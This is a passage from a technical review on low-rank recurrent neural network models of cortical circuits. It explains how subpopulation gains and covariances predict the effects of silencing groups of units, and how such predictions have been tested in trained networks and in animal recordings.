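With two subpopulations, it also matters which units are silenced. In the match-to-sample example, silencing 1,046 units at random would remove about 779 from the larger group and 267 from the smaller, so the proportions would hardly change. Silencing the entire smaller group removes the same number of units but eliminates one of the two components that the task requires. The predicted damage therefore differs between the two procedures in a model with two subpopulations, but not in a model with one.

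The resampling test shows how many groups are sufficient for the task, but training might produce several distinct groups even when the task needs only one. ePAIRS could reveal these groups, and silencing one of them might still impair that particular network.

### A network model of auditory cortex

Barbosa and colleagues used resampling in a study of how rats select the relevant feature of a sound. Each sound combined a high or low pitch with a burst of noise from the left or right. In location blocks, the rats had to go to the left port if the noise came from the left and not respond if it came from the right. In pitch blocks, they had to go to the right port if the pitch was low and not respond if it was high.

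Barbosa and colleagues trained rank-one networks on a simplified version of the task with three outputs: −1 for left, 0 for no response and +1 for right. They fixed the readout weights and the loadings on the two signals at random values, and trained only $m$, $n$ and the loadings on the context cues. Networks resampled from one or two groups performed poorly, but those resampled from three were nearly as accurate as the trained networks.

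Two of the groups, A and B, each pass on one signal in the context where it is relevant. The third group, which Barbosa and colleagues call population 0, has a negative covariance between $m$ and $n$. It pulls the latent variable back to zero, and they found this pull essential for the no-response output. That extra output probably explains why this task needs three groups, while the ordinary context-dependent task needs only two.

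The model predicts that population 0 matters for the task, because silencing it would remove the negative feedback that holds the output at zero. An experimenter who looked only for units that respond to the cue would conclude that this group plays no part, since its gain does not change with context and its contribution to the output varies no more between contexts than that of a random group.

Barbosa and colleagues then looked for similar groups in recordings from the auditory cortex of six rats. They could not see the neurons' connections, so they sorted the neurons by their firing rates before each sound. Of 130 neurons, 48 fired less in location blocks, 36 fired less in pitch blocks and 46 showed no significant difference.

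This way of sorting can produce the same three groups in any brain area that responds to context, so finding them is not in itself evidence for the model. In the prefrontal cortex, it gave groups of 58, 36 and 37 neurons. The groups' activity during the sound is better evidence. In auditory cortex, the location and pitch groups separated the "go" and "no-go" sounds more strongly in their own context than groups formed from shuffled trials did (p = 0.03 and 0.004). The 46 unmodulated neurons did not show this effect, and none of the prefrontal groups showed it robustly. These results support the predicted grouping, but they come from recordings and do not show how silencing a group would affect a rat's behaviour.

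### Cases that need judgement

Small subpopulations are hard to characterise. One that contains 5% of a 512-unit network has only about 26 units from which to estimate 35 means, variances and covariances. Drawing a larger network from the fitted mixture reduces the noise in each draw but does not correct errors in the fit. Refitting from different random starts shows whether the same units are grouped together each time, and training a larger network provides more units per subpopulation.

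Some groups may have no function in the task, so there can be more clusters than functional groups. Dubreuil and colleagues trained one network on the context-dependent task with different training settings and found that a mixture of four Gaussians described it. Three of the groups performed the task, and the fourth had no part in it. The experimenter has to identify the idle units from their covariances, because a group whose gain never changes may be idle, like this fourth group, or essential, like population 0 in the auditory model.

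The same example shows that networks can solve one task with different groupings of units. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of variation in 3,400 recurrent networks trained on four tasks, and found that networks with similar performance can have very different internal solutions. A grouping found in one network may therefore not apply to another, so the experimenter should sort the units separately in each network.

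Heavy-tailed loadings, where a few units have far larger values than a Gaussian would produce, are a more serious difficulty. Suppose 90% of the units have a covariance of 1 between $m$ and $n$, and the other 10% have loadings three times as large, giving a covariance of 9. Each set contributes 0.9 to the overlap, for a total of 1.8. If both sets centre on zero and have the same correlations, ePAIRS will not detect the difference, because it compares only the directions of the arrows, not their lengths. A single Gaussian with a covariance of 1.8 has the same overlap and may well pass the resampling test.

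The experimenter would then conclude that the units are interchangeable, and the prediction for silencing would be wrong. Activity along $m$ still sustains itself after a random tenth of the units is removed, which leaves an overlap of about 1.62, but not after the tenth with large loadings is removed, which leaves 0.9. A mixture of two Gaussians could separate the units with large loadings from the rest by their spread, even though the task needs only one subpopulation. The experimenter should check how much of the overlap comes from the units with the largest loadings before treating all the units as interchangeable.

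## Calculating what silencing a subpopulation will do

An experimenter who knows the size, means and covariances of each subpopulation can calculate the effect of silencing one from an equation for the latent variables. Each subpopulation has its own term in the equation, and silencing it removes that term. The main difficulty is that the size of the term depends on the gain of the units, which changes with the context and with the network's own activity.

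### From a sum over units to a sum over subpopulations

In a low-rank network, the recurrent drive on a latent variable is the average of $n_j\phi(x_j)$ over all units. Beiran and colleagues split this average by subpopulation and, for large networks, replace the average within each subpopulation with its expected value under a Gaussian distribution of loadings.

The expected value of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance. The covariance between $n$ and the output $\phi(x)$ looks hard to calculate because tanh is curved. But a unit's activation $x$ is a weighted sum of its loadings, so $n$ and $x$ are jointly Gaussian within a subpopulation, and a result called Stein's lemma applies:

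$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(n, \phi(x)\big) = \mathrm{Cov}(n, x)\; E\big[\phi'(x)\big]$$

Only the average slope of tanh therefore matters, and this is exact for Gaussian variables. For example, if $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and $n$ equals $x$, both sides are about 0.61.

For a rank-one network, the latent variable then obeys

$$\tau\frac{d\kappa}{dt} = -\kappa + \sum_{p=1}^{P} \alpha_p \left[ a_n^{(p)}\,\bar\phi_p + \Big(\sigma_{nm}^{(p)}\kappa + \sum_{s} \sigma_{nI_s}^{(p)} v_s\Big)\, g_p \right]$$

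Here $\alpha_p$ is the share of units in subpopulation $p$, $a_n^{(p)}$ is the mean of their loadings $n$, $\bar\phi_p$ is their average output and $g_p$ is their average gain. Within subpopulation $p$, $\sigma_{nm}^{(p)}$ is the covariance of $n$ with $m$, and $\sigma_{nI_s}^{(p)}$ is the covariance of $n$ with the loadings on input $s$. At higher rank, each latent variable has an equation of this form, and $\sigma_{nm}^{(p)}\kappa$ becomes a sum over all the latent variables. Beiran and colleagues wrote the result for a constant input, but the same steps work for several changing inputs.

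If all the loadings average zero within each subpopulation, the part with $\bar\phi_p$ disappears and the equation becomes

$$\tau\frac{d\kappa}{dt} = -\kappa + \tilde\sigma_{nm}\,\kappa + \sum_s \tilde\sigma_{nI_s} v_s, \qquad \tilde\sigma_{ab} = \sum_{p=1}^{P} \alpha_p\,\sigma_{ab}^{(p)}\, g_p$$

Each $\tilde\sigma$ is an effective coupling. The coupling $\tilde\sigma_{nI_s}$ measures how strongly signal $s$ drives the latent variable, and $\tilde\sigma_{nm}$, the recurrence, measures how strongly the latent variable sustains itself. The equation is nonlinear because the gains inside the couplings depend on $\kappa$ and on the inputs.

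To find the average gain, the experimenter needs the spread of activations in the subpopulation. With zero means and uncorrelated loadings on $m$ and the inputs, the variance of the activations is

$$\Delta_p = \sigma_{m^2}^{(p)}\kappa^2 + \sum_s \sigma_{I_s^2}^{(p)} v_s^2$$

and $g_p$ is the average of $1 - \tanh^2(x)$ over a Gaussian with that variance. It falls slowly, from 0.83 at a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.61 at 1, and reaches 0.1 only at about 8. A single unit already has a gain of 0.1 at an activation of 1.8, but a group centred on zero always contains some units on the steep part of the curve. A cue can saturate a group with much weaker input if the group's loadings on it mostly share a sign.

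### Two routes to damage

Zero silencing of subpopulation $p$ deletes its bracket from the sum. The weights of the remaining units do not change, so the factor $1/N$ stays the same, as do the other values of $\alpha$, which no longer add up to one. The activation of each remaining unit still depends only on $\kappa$, the outside inputs and its own loadings, so silencing can change the gain of these units only through $\kappa$. A context cue that saturated a group before silencing will still saturate it.

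Silencing also removes the group's share of the readout, in which Valente and colleagues sum the outputs of all the units with weights $w_i$. Stein's lemma applies here too. With zero means, and readout weights that correlate only with $m$, the output is

$$z = N\sum_{p=1}^{P}\alpha_p\,\sigma_{wm}^{(p)}\,g_p\,\kappa$$

Suppose a network has two groups of equal size, an active one with a gain of 0.8 and a saturated one with a gain of 0.1, and the covariance between $w$ and $m$ is 1 in both. Each unit of $\kappa$ then adds $0.45N$ to the output. Silencing the active group reduces this to $0.05N$, so the output would shrink even if some other mechanism kept $\kappa$ at its old value. Silencing the saturated group reduces it only to $0.40N$.

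Silenced units still receive input, so an experimenter can still calculate the latent variable $\kappa$ by projecting the activations of all the units onto $m$, and can use it to distinguish the two kinds of damage. If $\kappa$ still differs between the two choices and only the output has failed, a new readout trained on the remaining units should restore much of the accuracy, but it cannot recover a choice that $\kappa$ no longer encodes.

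The prediction for one subpopulation and one task condition therefore takes five steps:

1. Run the intact low-rank model and calculate the average gain of each subpopulation.
2. Multiply each subpopulation's covariances by its size and its gain.
3. Add up these products, leaving out the subpopulation to be silenced.
4. Solve the equation for $\kappa$ again, updating the gains as $\kappa$ changes.
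5. Calculate the output from the remaining units.

Running the low-rank model with the units removed gives the predicted accuracy directly, without the large-network approximation. Calculating by subpopulation is still worthwhile because it identifies the coupling responsible for a failure and shows how close the network is to losing a function.

### Case 1: a random part of a single subpopulation

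In a rank-one network with one subpopulation, zero means and no outside input, the equation is $\tau\, d\kappa/dt = -\kappa + \sigma g\kappa$, where $\sigma$ is the overlap between $m$ and $n$. The network can store a choice as a non-zero value of $\kappa$ at which the recurrent drive balances the leak, so that $\sigma g = 1$. Since $g$, the gain of tanh, never exceeds 1, this requires $\sigma > 1$.

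Silencing a random fraction $f$ of the units reduces the overlap to $(1-f)\sigma$, so the stored choice disappears at

$$f = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

For the earlier example with $\sigma = 1.5$, this is the limit of one third. Solving the equation with a variance of 1 for the $m$ loadings also gives the gain and the stored value of $\kappa$:

| Units silenced | Remaining overlap | Average gain at the stored choice | Stored value of κ |
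|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 1.35 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 20% | 1.20 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 30% | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 40% | 0.90 | – | 0 |

The stored value shrinks well before it disappears. As $\kappa$ falls, the remaining units move back towards the steep part of tanh, and their rising gain partly compensates for the missing units. The output is proportional to $\kappa$, so it falls to 58% of its original size after 20% of units are silenced and to 27% after 30%. Its sign would still be correct in a network without noise, but noise should cause errors before silencing reaches the limit of one third.

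Past the limit, the network's memory fades gradually. With 40% of the units silenced, recurrence near $\kappa = 0$ is 0.9, and activity decays with a time constant of $\tau/(1-0.9) = 10\tau$. If $\tau$ is 100 milliseconds, this time constant is one second, so the network could still do well on a task with a delay of 100 milliseconds. The equation therefore predicts that accuracy will decline gradually when around one third of the units are silenced, with the exact fraction depending on the noise and the delay.

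At higher rank, the overlaps form a matrix, and random silencing multiplies all its eigenvalues by $1-f$. Beiran and colleagues showed that if these eigenvalues are real and distinct, only the largest can produce a stable pair of stored states in a single zero-mean subpopulation. The same formula applies, with that eigenvalue in place of $\sigma$. If a complex pair has the largest real part and that part exceeds 1, the network oscillates at a frequency equal to the imaginary part divided by the real part. Random silencing shrinks both parts by the same factor, so it should leave the frequency unchanged until the real part falls to 1 and the oscillation stops.

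Beiran and colleagues point out that deleting single neurons has little effect on such a network, because its function depends on the statistics of the loadings rather than on individually set weights.

### Groups that saturate at different levels of activity

When there are several subpopulations, the covariances alone can give the wrong prediction, because each group's influence also depends on its gain. For example, Beiran and colleagues designed a rank-one network with two equal groups, in which the covariance between $m$ and $n$ is −10 in one group and 4.5 in the other. The $m$ loadings have a variance of 1.98 in the group with negative covariance and 0.02 in the other, so the negative group saturates much sooner as $\kappa$ grows.

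At $\kappa = 0$, both gains are 1 and recurrence is $\tfrac12(-10 + 4.5) = -2.75$, so small disturbances die away. At $\kappa \approx 6.5$, the gain is 0.09 for the negative group but still 0.64 for the positive group. Recurrence is then $\tfrac12(-10 \times 0.09 + 4.5 \times 0.64)$, which is 1 apart from rounding, so activity can sustain itself. The network has three stable states, at $\kappa = 0$ and $\kappa \approx \pm 6.5$.

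Silencing the negative group raises recurrence at zero to 2.25. The state at zero becomes unstable, and the other two states move out to about ±11. The network can still store a choice, but it can no longer remain in the undecided state at zero. Silencing the positive group leaves recurrence negative at every level of activity, so only the state at zero remains. An experimenter who looked only at the total overlap of −2.75 would wrongly conclude that even the intact network cannot store anything.

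### Case 2: gain as the switch between contexts

In this design, the network's own activity determines which group is active. In the context-dependent decision task, the cue determines this by saturating one group, so the signal that group relays has little effect on $\kappa$.

Valente and colleagues found this arrangement in a rank-one model fitted to a full-rank network. Two populations in the model had strong loadings on the context cues, and the cues changed the two populations' gains in opposite directions. The gains of the same units in the full-rank network changed in the same way.

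In this illustrative example, two subpopulations each contain half the units, and all means are zero. Group 1 relays signal A and group 2 relays signal B. In each group, $n$ has a covariance of 2 with the loadings on the relayed signal and a covariance of 2 with $m$. The cue saturates one group, which has a gain of 0.1, while the active group has a gain of 0.8.

In context A, group 1 is active. The coupling of signal A is $\tfrac12 \times 2 \times 0.8 = 0.8$, and the coupling of signal B is $\tfrac12 \times 2 \times 0.1 = 0.1$. The recurrence, summed over both groups, is $0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9$. The integration time, over which the network accumulates evidence before that evidence leaks away, is $\tau$ divided by one minus the recurrence.

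| Condition | Coupling of A | Coupling of B | Recurrence | Integration time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context A, intact | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10τ |
| Context A, group 1 silenced | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1τ |
| Context B, intact | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 10τ |
| Context B, group 1 silenced | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5τ |

Silencing group 1 destroys the network's ability to choose correctly in context A, because signal A no longer reaches $\kappa$. Signal B still reaches it, but weakly. A constant B signal of size 1 now moves $\kappa$ to only $0.1/(1-0.1) \approx 0.11$, whereas an A signal of the same size moved it to $0.8/(1-0.9) = 8$ before silencing. The network's choices would be random with moderate noise, but with very little noise they would follow the sign of B, and so be right when the two signals agree and wrong when they conflict. If the signals are independent, average accuracy is 50% in both cases,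 so the experimenter has to score each combination of signals separately to tell the cases apart.

In the spared context, B, the network keeps its coupling to the relevant signal but loses the saturated group's small contribution to recurrence. This halves the integration time, because recurrence was 0.9, and even a small loss has a large effect when recurrence is close to 1. Silencing also helps slightly, because signal A no longer leaks into the choice.

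The loss of accuracy in context B depends on where the noise enters. For a constant signal lasting $8\tau$, $\kappa$ reaches 4.4 per unit of signal in the intact network and 3.2 after silencing, a drop of 28%. But silencing also shortens the integration time, so less noise accumulates. If all the noise comes in with the signals, the signal-to-noise ratio falls by only about 6%, enough to lower an accuracy of 95% to about 94%. Noise added at the readout or a long delay before the response would make the loss larger. An experimenter who measures only accuracy on easy trials could well miss the weakening, so it is better to use weak signals or measure the decay of $\kappa$ directly.

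The prediction also depends on which couplings each group controls. In the trained network with three working groups and one idle group, each working group controls a single effective coupling. Silencing the group that relays signal A should leave performance in context B fully intact, because recurrence comes from a different group. Silencing the group that provides recurrence should impair integration in both contexts.

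The groups are easy to mislabel. Group 1 relays signal A, but it needs large loadings on cue B to saturate in context B. An experimenter who named the groups after their strongest cue would call it population B, and could then predict that silencing it would cause failure in the wrong context.

### What fixed gains leave out

Case 2 keeps the gains fixed at 0.8 and 0.1. In a real network, they change during the trial and can change again after silencing. In case 1, for example, silencing 20% of the units raises the average gain from 0.67 to 0.83. In context B of case 2, a smaller $\kappa$ after silencing could likewise raise the gain of group 2 and restore some of the lost recurrence.

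A model with fixed gains also cannot store a choice. With a constant recurrence of 0.9, $\kappa$ always returns to zero after the signal ends, whereas a trained network may have recurrence above 1 near $\kappa = 0$ and settle into one of two states. Silencing could then eliminate those states, a larger change than shortening the integration time. Step 4 of the calculation covers both effects because it updates the gains as $\kappa$ changes. At rank one, this adds little work because there is only one variable to track through the trial.

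*Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* shows that rank-one networks can switch contexts only through input modulation, in which the context changes how strongly each signal drives the network. Rank-three networks can also use selection-vector modulation, in which the context changes the recurrent dynamics and so changes which inputs the network accumulates. The paper derives an explicit formula for the effective coupling in these networks by linearising their dynamics around a line of nearly stable states.

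In higher-rank networks, a signal may reach the choice through an intermediate latent variable, so predicting the effect of silencing requires the full set of couplings between latent variables. Suppose signal A drives $\kappa_2$ with a coupling of 0.8, $\kappa_2$ has a recurrence of 0.2, and $\kappa_2$ drives the choice variable $\kappa_1$ with a coupling of 0.5. For slowly changing signals, the total coupling of A to the choice is $0.8 \times 0.5/(1 - 0.2) = 0.5$. If one subpopulation provides the whole coupling from $\kappa_2$ to $\kappa_1$, silencing it completely blocks A from reaching the choice, even if its units have no covariance with the signal.

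### Subpopulations with non-zero means

Some networks rely on the means of the loadings, and for these the average output $\bar\phi_p$ replaces the gain used in the cases above. Beiran and colleagues analysed rank-two networks whose subpopulations sit at the corners of a regular polygon in connectivity space. For example, with four equal groups and identical loadings within each group, the group means on $(m^{(1)}, m^{(2)})$ are $(R_m, 0)$, $(0, R_m)$, $(-R_m, 0)$ and $(0, -R_m)$. The means on the two $n$ vectors follow the same pattern, with $R_n$ in place of $R_m$.

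Each latent variable then depends on two of the groups, and its recurrence is $\tfrac12 R_m R_n$ when its value is near zero. If $R_m R_n = 3$, the recurrence is 1.5, which is above 1, so each latent variable can hold a positive or negative value independently and the network can store two binary items. Silencing one group halves the recurrence of its latent variable to 0.75 and leaves the other at 1.5, so the network should lose one item and keep the other. Silencing a random quarter of the units would reduce both recurrences to about 1.13, and the network should still store both items, but more weakly.

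Fitted models can depend on both gain and average output. *Modeling neuromodulator-driven cortical dynamics with low-rank recurrent neural networks*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes networks fitted to prefrontal activity at different concentrations of norepinephrine. Its mean-field reduction has two populations whose gains and firing rates jointly determine whether the network has a line of stable states. In the fitted networks, this line exists at intermediate concentrations and collapses to a single resting state at low and high ones. Predicting the effect of silencing in such a network from the gain-weighted covariances alone would leave out part of the mechanism.

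### Zero silencing and clamped silencing

Under clamped silencing, each unit's output stays at its average $c_i$, so the subpopulation's gain term disappears, just as it does under zero silencing. What can remain is a constant drive on the latent variable:

$$b_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in p} n_i\, c_i$$

If the averages cover all trial types, and positive and negative signals and choices are equally common, the parts of $c_i$ that relate to signals and choices largely cancel. In a large network, a constant drive then remains only if the group's $n$ loadings correlate with its loadings on the cue, or if the $n$ loadings and the group's average output both have non-zero means. If neither condition holds, the two kinds of silencing have the same predicted effect on $\kappa$. In case 2, both abolish the choice in context A.

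Suppose, however, that group 1 in case 2 has a mean $n$ loading of 0.5 and an average output of 0.6 in both contexts. It supplies a drive of $\tfrac12 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.15$, which group 2 cancels in the intact network with a drive of −0.15. Zero silencing of group 1 leaves the −0.15 unopposed. In context B, where recurrence is now 0.8, this shifts $\kappa$ by $-0.15/(1-0.8) = -0.75$, as much as a false B signal of about −0.19 would. The network would then be biased towards negative answers in context B, which the silencing was supposed to spare. Clamped silencing removes signal A just as completely but avoids this bias because it preserves the 0.15 drive.

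Such a drive can also arise by chance in a network of 512 units. In case 2, if the $m$ and signal loadings have a variance of 1, the $n$ loadings must have a variance of at least 8 to allow the stated covariances. A saturated group of 256 such units would have a chance drive with a standard deviation of about 0.08, close to the coupling of the irrelevant signal. Training may have adjusted the rest of the network to offset this drive. The experimenter should therefore calculate $b_p$ from the actual loadings, even when the fitted means and cue covariances are near zero.

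The choice of trials to average over also matters. If $n$ correlates with a cue, averaging within each context preserves that context's drive, while averaging across contexts replaces it with a mixture of the two. Averaging over trials with only one choice is worse. If the experimenter clamps 40% of the units in case 1 at their average output on positive trials, the clamped units push $\kappa$ towards the positive stored value of 0.84 on every trial. The negative state then disappears, and the apparent memory of a positive choice is a product of the clamp.

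### Match-to-sample: gain changes the recurrent dynamics

In the delayed match-to-sample task, a stimulus pushes the latent variables in some direction and also changes how they affect each other. In the trained rank-two network, stimulus A changes the gain of the larger of the two groups. This creates negative feedback from the second latent variable to the first, and the activity starts to rotate in the plane of the two variables. Its final state depends on its starting state, so the same stimulus can produce a different answer after A than after B.

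A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the groups produce this. The larger group holds three quarters of the units. All means are zero and both gains are 1 when activity is low and no stimulus is present. The products of size and covariance are:

| Coupling | Larger group | Smaller group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ₁ to itself | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| κ₂ to itself | 0.10 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
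| κ₂ to κ₁ | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| κ₁ to κ₂ | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Without a stimulus, the contributions to the coupling from $\kappa_2$ to $\kappa_1$ cancel. The eigenvalues are 1.5 and 1.3, and the network has one pair of stable states in which it can store the first stimulus. If stimulus A reduces the gain of the larger group to 0.2, the coupling from $\kappa_2$ to $\kappa_1$ becomes $0.2 \times 0.75 - 0.75 = -0.6$. Now $\kappa_1$ increases $\kappa_2$ while $\kappa_2$ decreases $\kappa_1$, so the activity rotates. The rotation persists because the real part of the eigenvalues, 1.24, is still above 1.

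Silencing the larger group makes the rotation permanent. The coupling from $\kappa_2$ to $\kappa_1$ stays at −0.75 with or without a stimulus, and the remaining couplings produce an oscillation with a period of about $11\tau$. The network stays active during the delay, but its activity keeps rotating, so its response should depend on the delay's length.

Silencing the smaller group instead leaves a largest eigenvalue of 0.3, so activity decays with a time constant of about $1.4\tau$. After a delay of several $\tau$, the first stimulus has decayed away and the network can respond only to the second, which gives 50% accuracy when matches and mismatches are equally common. Accuracy could therefore be near chance after silencing either group, but only silencing the larger one should make the answers vary with the delay.

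Silencing a random quarter of the units removes as many units as silencing the smaller group, but multiplies every coupling by 0.75. The largest eigenvalue without a stimulus is then about 1.13, so the network can still store the first stimulus. Under stimulus A, the real part of the eigenvalues falls to 0.93, so the rotation slowly dies out, with a time constant of about $14\tau$. Accuracy should therefore fall somewhat, but probably much less than when either whole group is silenced.

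Training can also produce a two-population solution to this task, which Valente, Dubreuil and Ostojic describe in a conference poster. Stimulus A saturates one population and stimulus B the other. Silencing the population that A saturates would leave the recurrent couplings during the delay much as they are while stimulus A is on. When stimulus B arrived, it would saturate the remaining population, leaving almost no recurrent coupling. The equations therefore predict the largest loss of recurrence on trials with stimulus B, or on trials with stimulus A if the other population is silenced instead.

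## Silencing the units and scoring the prediction

Before testing a prediction, the experimenter has to decide what replaces the silenced output, how long the silencing lasts, which other groups to silence for comparison and how to score the network's answers. A poor choice on any of these can lead the experimenter to reject a correct prediction or accept a wrong one.

### Zero, clamped or noise

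Zero and clamped silencing both hold a unit's output constant. A third method replaces the output with noise. *Contributions of cortical neuron firing patterns, synaptic connectivity, and plasticity* replaces a silenced spiking unit's effect on other units with a train of randomly timed spikes at the same average rate. Those units still receive as much input as before, so any loss of performance must come from the missing information in the spike timing. A separate step removes the unit from the readout by setting its readout weight to zero. An experimenter can therefore remove a unit from only the recurrent dynamics or only the readout, and find out which removal causes the loss of performance.

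The equivalent in a rate network is to give each silenced unit random values with the same mean and spread as its normal output. This preserves the average drive, as clamping does, but adds noise to the latent variable. If 256 of 512 units are silenced this way, the $n$ loadings have a variance of 8, and the outputs vary independently with a variance of 0.4, the drive on $\kappa$ fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.06. This noise is small compared with a relevant signal with a coupling of 0.8, but not compared with an irrelevant one with a coupling of 0.1.

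The choice between zero and clamped silencing can reverse a conclusion, as it did in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*. The study used 20 networks of 100 units, which had learned to produce one of four rhythms after a brief cue: theta (4–7 Hz), alpha (8–13 Hz), beta (14–29 Hz) or gamma (30–50 Hz). The output was the average activity of all the units, and the score was the power of that output within the cued band, as a fraction of its value in the intact network. Clamping a tenth of the units gave these median scores:

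| Units clamped | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Slowest 10% | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.96 |

Half the gamma power remained even with the slowest 40% of units clamped. But zero silencing the slowest units strongly disturbed both beta and gamma, and the damage did not grow steadily with the number of units silenced. The fast rhythms need the slow units' average output, which helps set the gains throughout the network, but they don't need the slow units' oscillations. An experimenter who used only zero silencing might have concluded that those oscillations were necessary. In one network, changing the gains from their beta values to their gamma values, with every weight fixed, moved the frequency of the main unstable oscillation from the beta band into the gamma band.

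The clamp held each unit at its average for the current rhythm, so the clamped values still gave the networks information about which rhythm to produce. The result therefore shows that the slow units need not oscillate if they stay at their usual averages, but it does not show that the networks could do without them.

### Silencing for a whole trial or part of it

Silencing a group for the whole trial shows whether the network needs it, and silencing it for part of the trial can show when. In case 2 of the calculations, group 1 relays signal A in context A and also supplies most of the recurrence there. In the intact network, a constant signal of size 1 that lasts $8\tau$ brings $\kappa$ to 4.4. If group 1 is silenced during only the first half of the signal, the network misses the early evidence but accumulates the rest, and $\kappa$ reaches 2.6. If group 1 is silenced during only the second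 half, $\kappa$ ends at 0.07, because the evidence already collected leaks away without recurrence. Although the silencing lasts equally long in both cases, the network would probably still choose well in the first and would be close to chance in the second.

Silencing from the start of a trial can also stop a network from reaching its normal working state. In the rhythm-switching networks, the silencing began with the cue and covered the transition into each new rhythm. The fast units may therefore be needed to start the beta and gamma rhythms, not only to sustain them. Silencing them after a rhythm had settled would separate the two possibilities.

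Shen, Rungratsameetaweemana and colleagues (2025), in *ALM enables contextual decision-making via dynamic reconfiguration of local circuits*, trained mice to lick in one direction or another in response to a test odour, depending on an earlier context odour. Silencing with light during the context and delay periods impaired the mice's performance. Imaging of the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM), an area at the front of the brain, showed distinct populations that encode the context, the test odours and the choice. The silencing result is about when activity is needed. To test a prediction from a low-rank model, an experimenter would have to silence one of those populations and spare the others.

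### Random groups of equal size

Silencing a random group of the same size shows how much damage comes from losing that many units. The model predicts that this damage can be considerable but is equal in both contexts. Suppose the intact network in case 2 is 95% accurate in each context, all the noise enters with the signals and the gains stay fixed. Silencing a random half of the units halves every coupling. The recurrence falls from 0.9 to 0.45, the signal-to-noise ratio of $\kappa$ falls by about a third, and accuracy drops to about 87% in both contexts. Silencing group 1, which is also half the network, reduces accuracy to 50% in context A and 94% in context B.

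One random group is not enough, because it may by chance contain more units from one subpopulation than from the other. If the chosen group does more damage than each of 99 random groups, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 100. With five random groups, it is 1 in 6. The rhythm-switching study averaged the scores for random silencing over five random subsets at each step. Five subsets are few for one network, but the comparison is more convincing across 20 networks. It was most useful for theta, because clamping any 10% of the units, whether fast, slow or random, abolished or strongly suppressed that rhythm. Without the random subsets, the collapse of theta after clamping the fastest units would have looked like evidence that theta depends on those units in particular.

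### Scoring the errors

Overall accuracy does not capture most of what a low-rank model predicts. The four damaged networks below all have 75% overall accuracy on the context-dependent decision task if the two contexts are equally common and the signals are independent.

| Damage | Context A, signals agree | Context A, signals conflict | Context B | Correct answer positive | Correct answer negative |
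|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices in context A | 50% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Choices follow signal B in both contexts | 100% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| More noise in both contexts | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Bias towards negative answers | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 100% |

Only the first two outcomes match the prediction for silencing a group that relays signal A, and they differ in whether signal B takes over. Random silencing would produce the excess noise, and zero silencing could cause the bias by removing a constant drive. An experimenter who scored only overall accuracy could count all four outcomes as successes.

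A choice matrix separates these cases. Its rows are the strengths of signal A, its columns are the strengths of signal B, and each cell holds the fraction of positive answers in one context. In context A, an intact network's fraction of positive answers rises with signal A and doesn't depend on signal B. If signal A no longer reaches the latent variable, the fraction stops changing with signal A. If signal B determines the answers instead, the fraction changes with signal B. A weaker network keeps the right pattern but has a more gradual transition, and a bias moves the boundary between positive and negative answers.

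Detecting a small predicted loss of accuracy takes many trials. A drop from 95% to 94% reaches two standard errors only with about 4,200 trials in each condition, while a drop from 95% to 50% needs fewer than ten. In an artificial network, the experimenter can reduce the number of trials needed by running the intact and silenced versions on the same signals and noise.

### Tests inside low-rank networks

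Dubreuil and colleagues silenced subpopulations in low-rank networks that they had trained directly on the task, so they tested only whether a few subpopulations and their effective couplings explain what the units do.

The most detailed case is the network for the context-dependent decision task that has three working groups and an idle one. If the couplings have the same values as in case 2, but with all the recurrence in a group of its own, and the intact network is again 95% accurate, the calculation gives these accuracies:

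| Group silenced | Context A | Context B |
|---|---|---|
| Relays signal A | 50% | 95% |
| Relays signal B | 95% | 50% |
| Supplies recurrence | 80% | 80% |
| Not involved | 95% | 95% |

Without the recurrence group, the network decides using only the most recent evidence. In a choice matrix, this would make the transition more gradual in both contexts, while losing a relay would remove the transition in one context.

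Dubreuil and colleagues silenced each of the four groups in turn and plotted the resulting choice matrices and the units' gains in each context. The example is useful because it includes a prediction that silencing one group should not impair the network's performance. But it covers only one network, and the groups come from the same connections that the experimenter then silences, so it cannot show whether a low-rank model would predict the behaviour of a separate full-rank network.

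Dubreuil and colleagues tested a different prediction on the multisensory decision task, which needs only one subpopulation and no context cues. They gave a network context cues anyway, with cue vectors five times as strong as before. The cues pushed some units towards the saturated part of tanh. The units responded nonlinearly to combinations of context and signal, and the network's representation of the signals changed with the context. In recordings, these units could easily be mistaken for the specialised groups of the context-dependent task.

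Silencing the units most selective for context A or context B reduced performance about as much as silencing random units. A single-subpopulation model predicts this. If the cue loadings are unrelated to the other loadings, units with strong cue loadings have the same covariances as the rest, so silencing them should impair performance no more than silencing a random group. The impairment could even be slightly smaller in the context where the cue has saturated them. The test has a proper random control, and it shows that a change of gain matters only if the units whose gain changes also differ in their connections. This result, too, comes from a single network.

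### From a fitted model to a full-rank network

Valente and colleagues' test of the whole procedure is the strictest published, because they made the prediction with one network and silenced units in another. They used LINT to fit a rank-one model to the activity of a full-rank network that performed the context-dependent decision task with 100% accuracy. Clustering the model's loadings gave three groups of units, two of which had strong loadings on the context cues.

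In the fitted model, silencing either of these two groups reduced performance in one context but not in the other. Valente and colleagues then silenced the same units in the full-rank network and found the same pattern. According to the gain calculation, each group should be necessary in the context whose cue leaves its units unsaturated.

This pattern is hard to explain by general damage. If one group were just larger or more active, silencing it should hurt performance more in both contexts. The difference also can't be just that one context is more fragile, because each context needs a different group and can do without the other. The model had also been fitted only to the intact network, so silencing tested it on a new condition.

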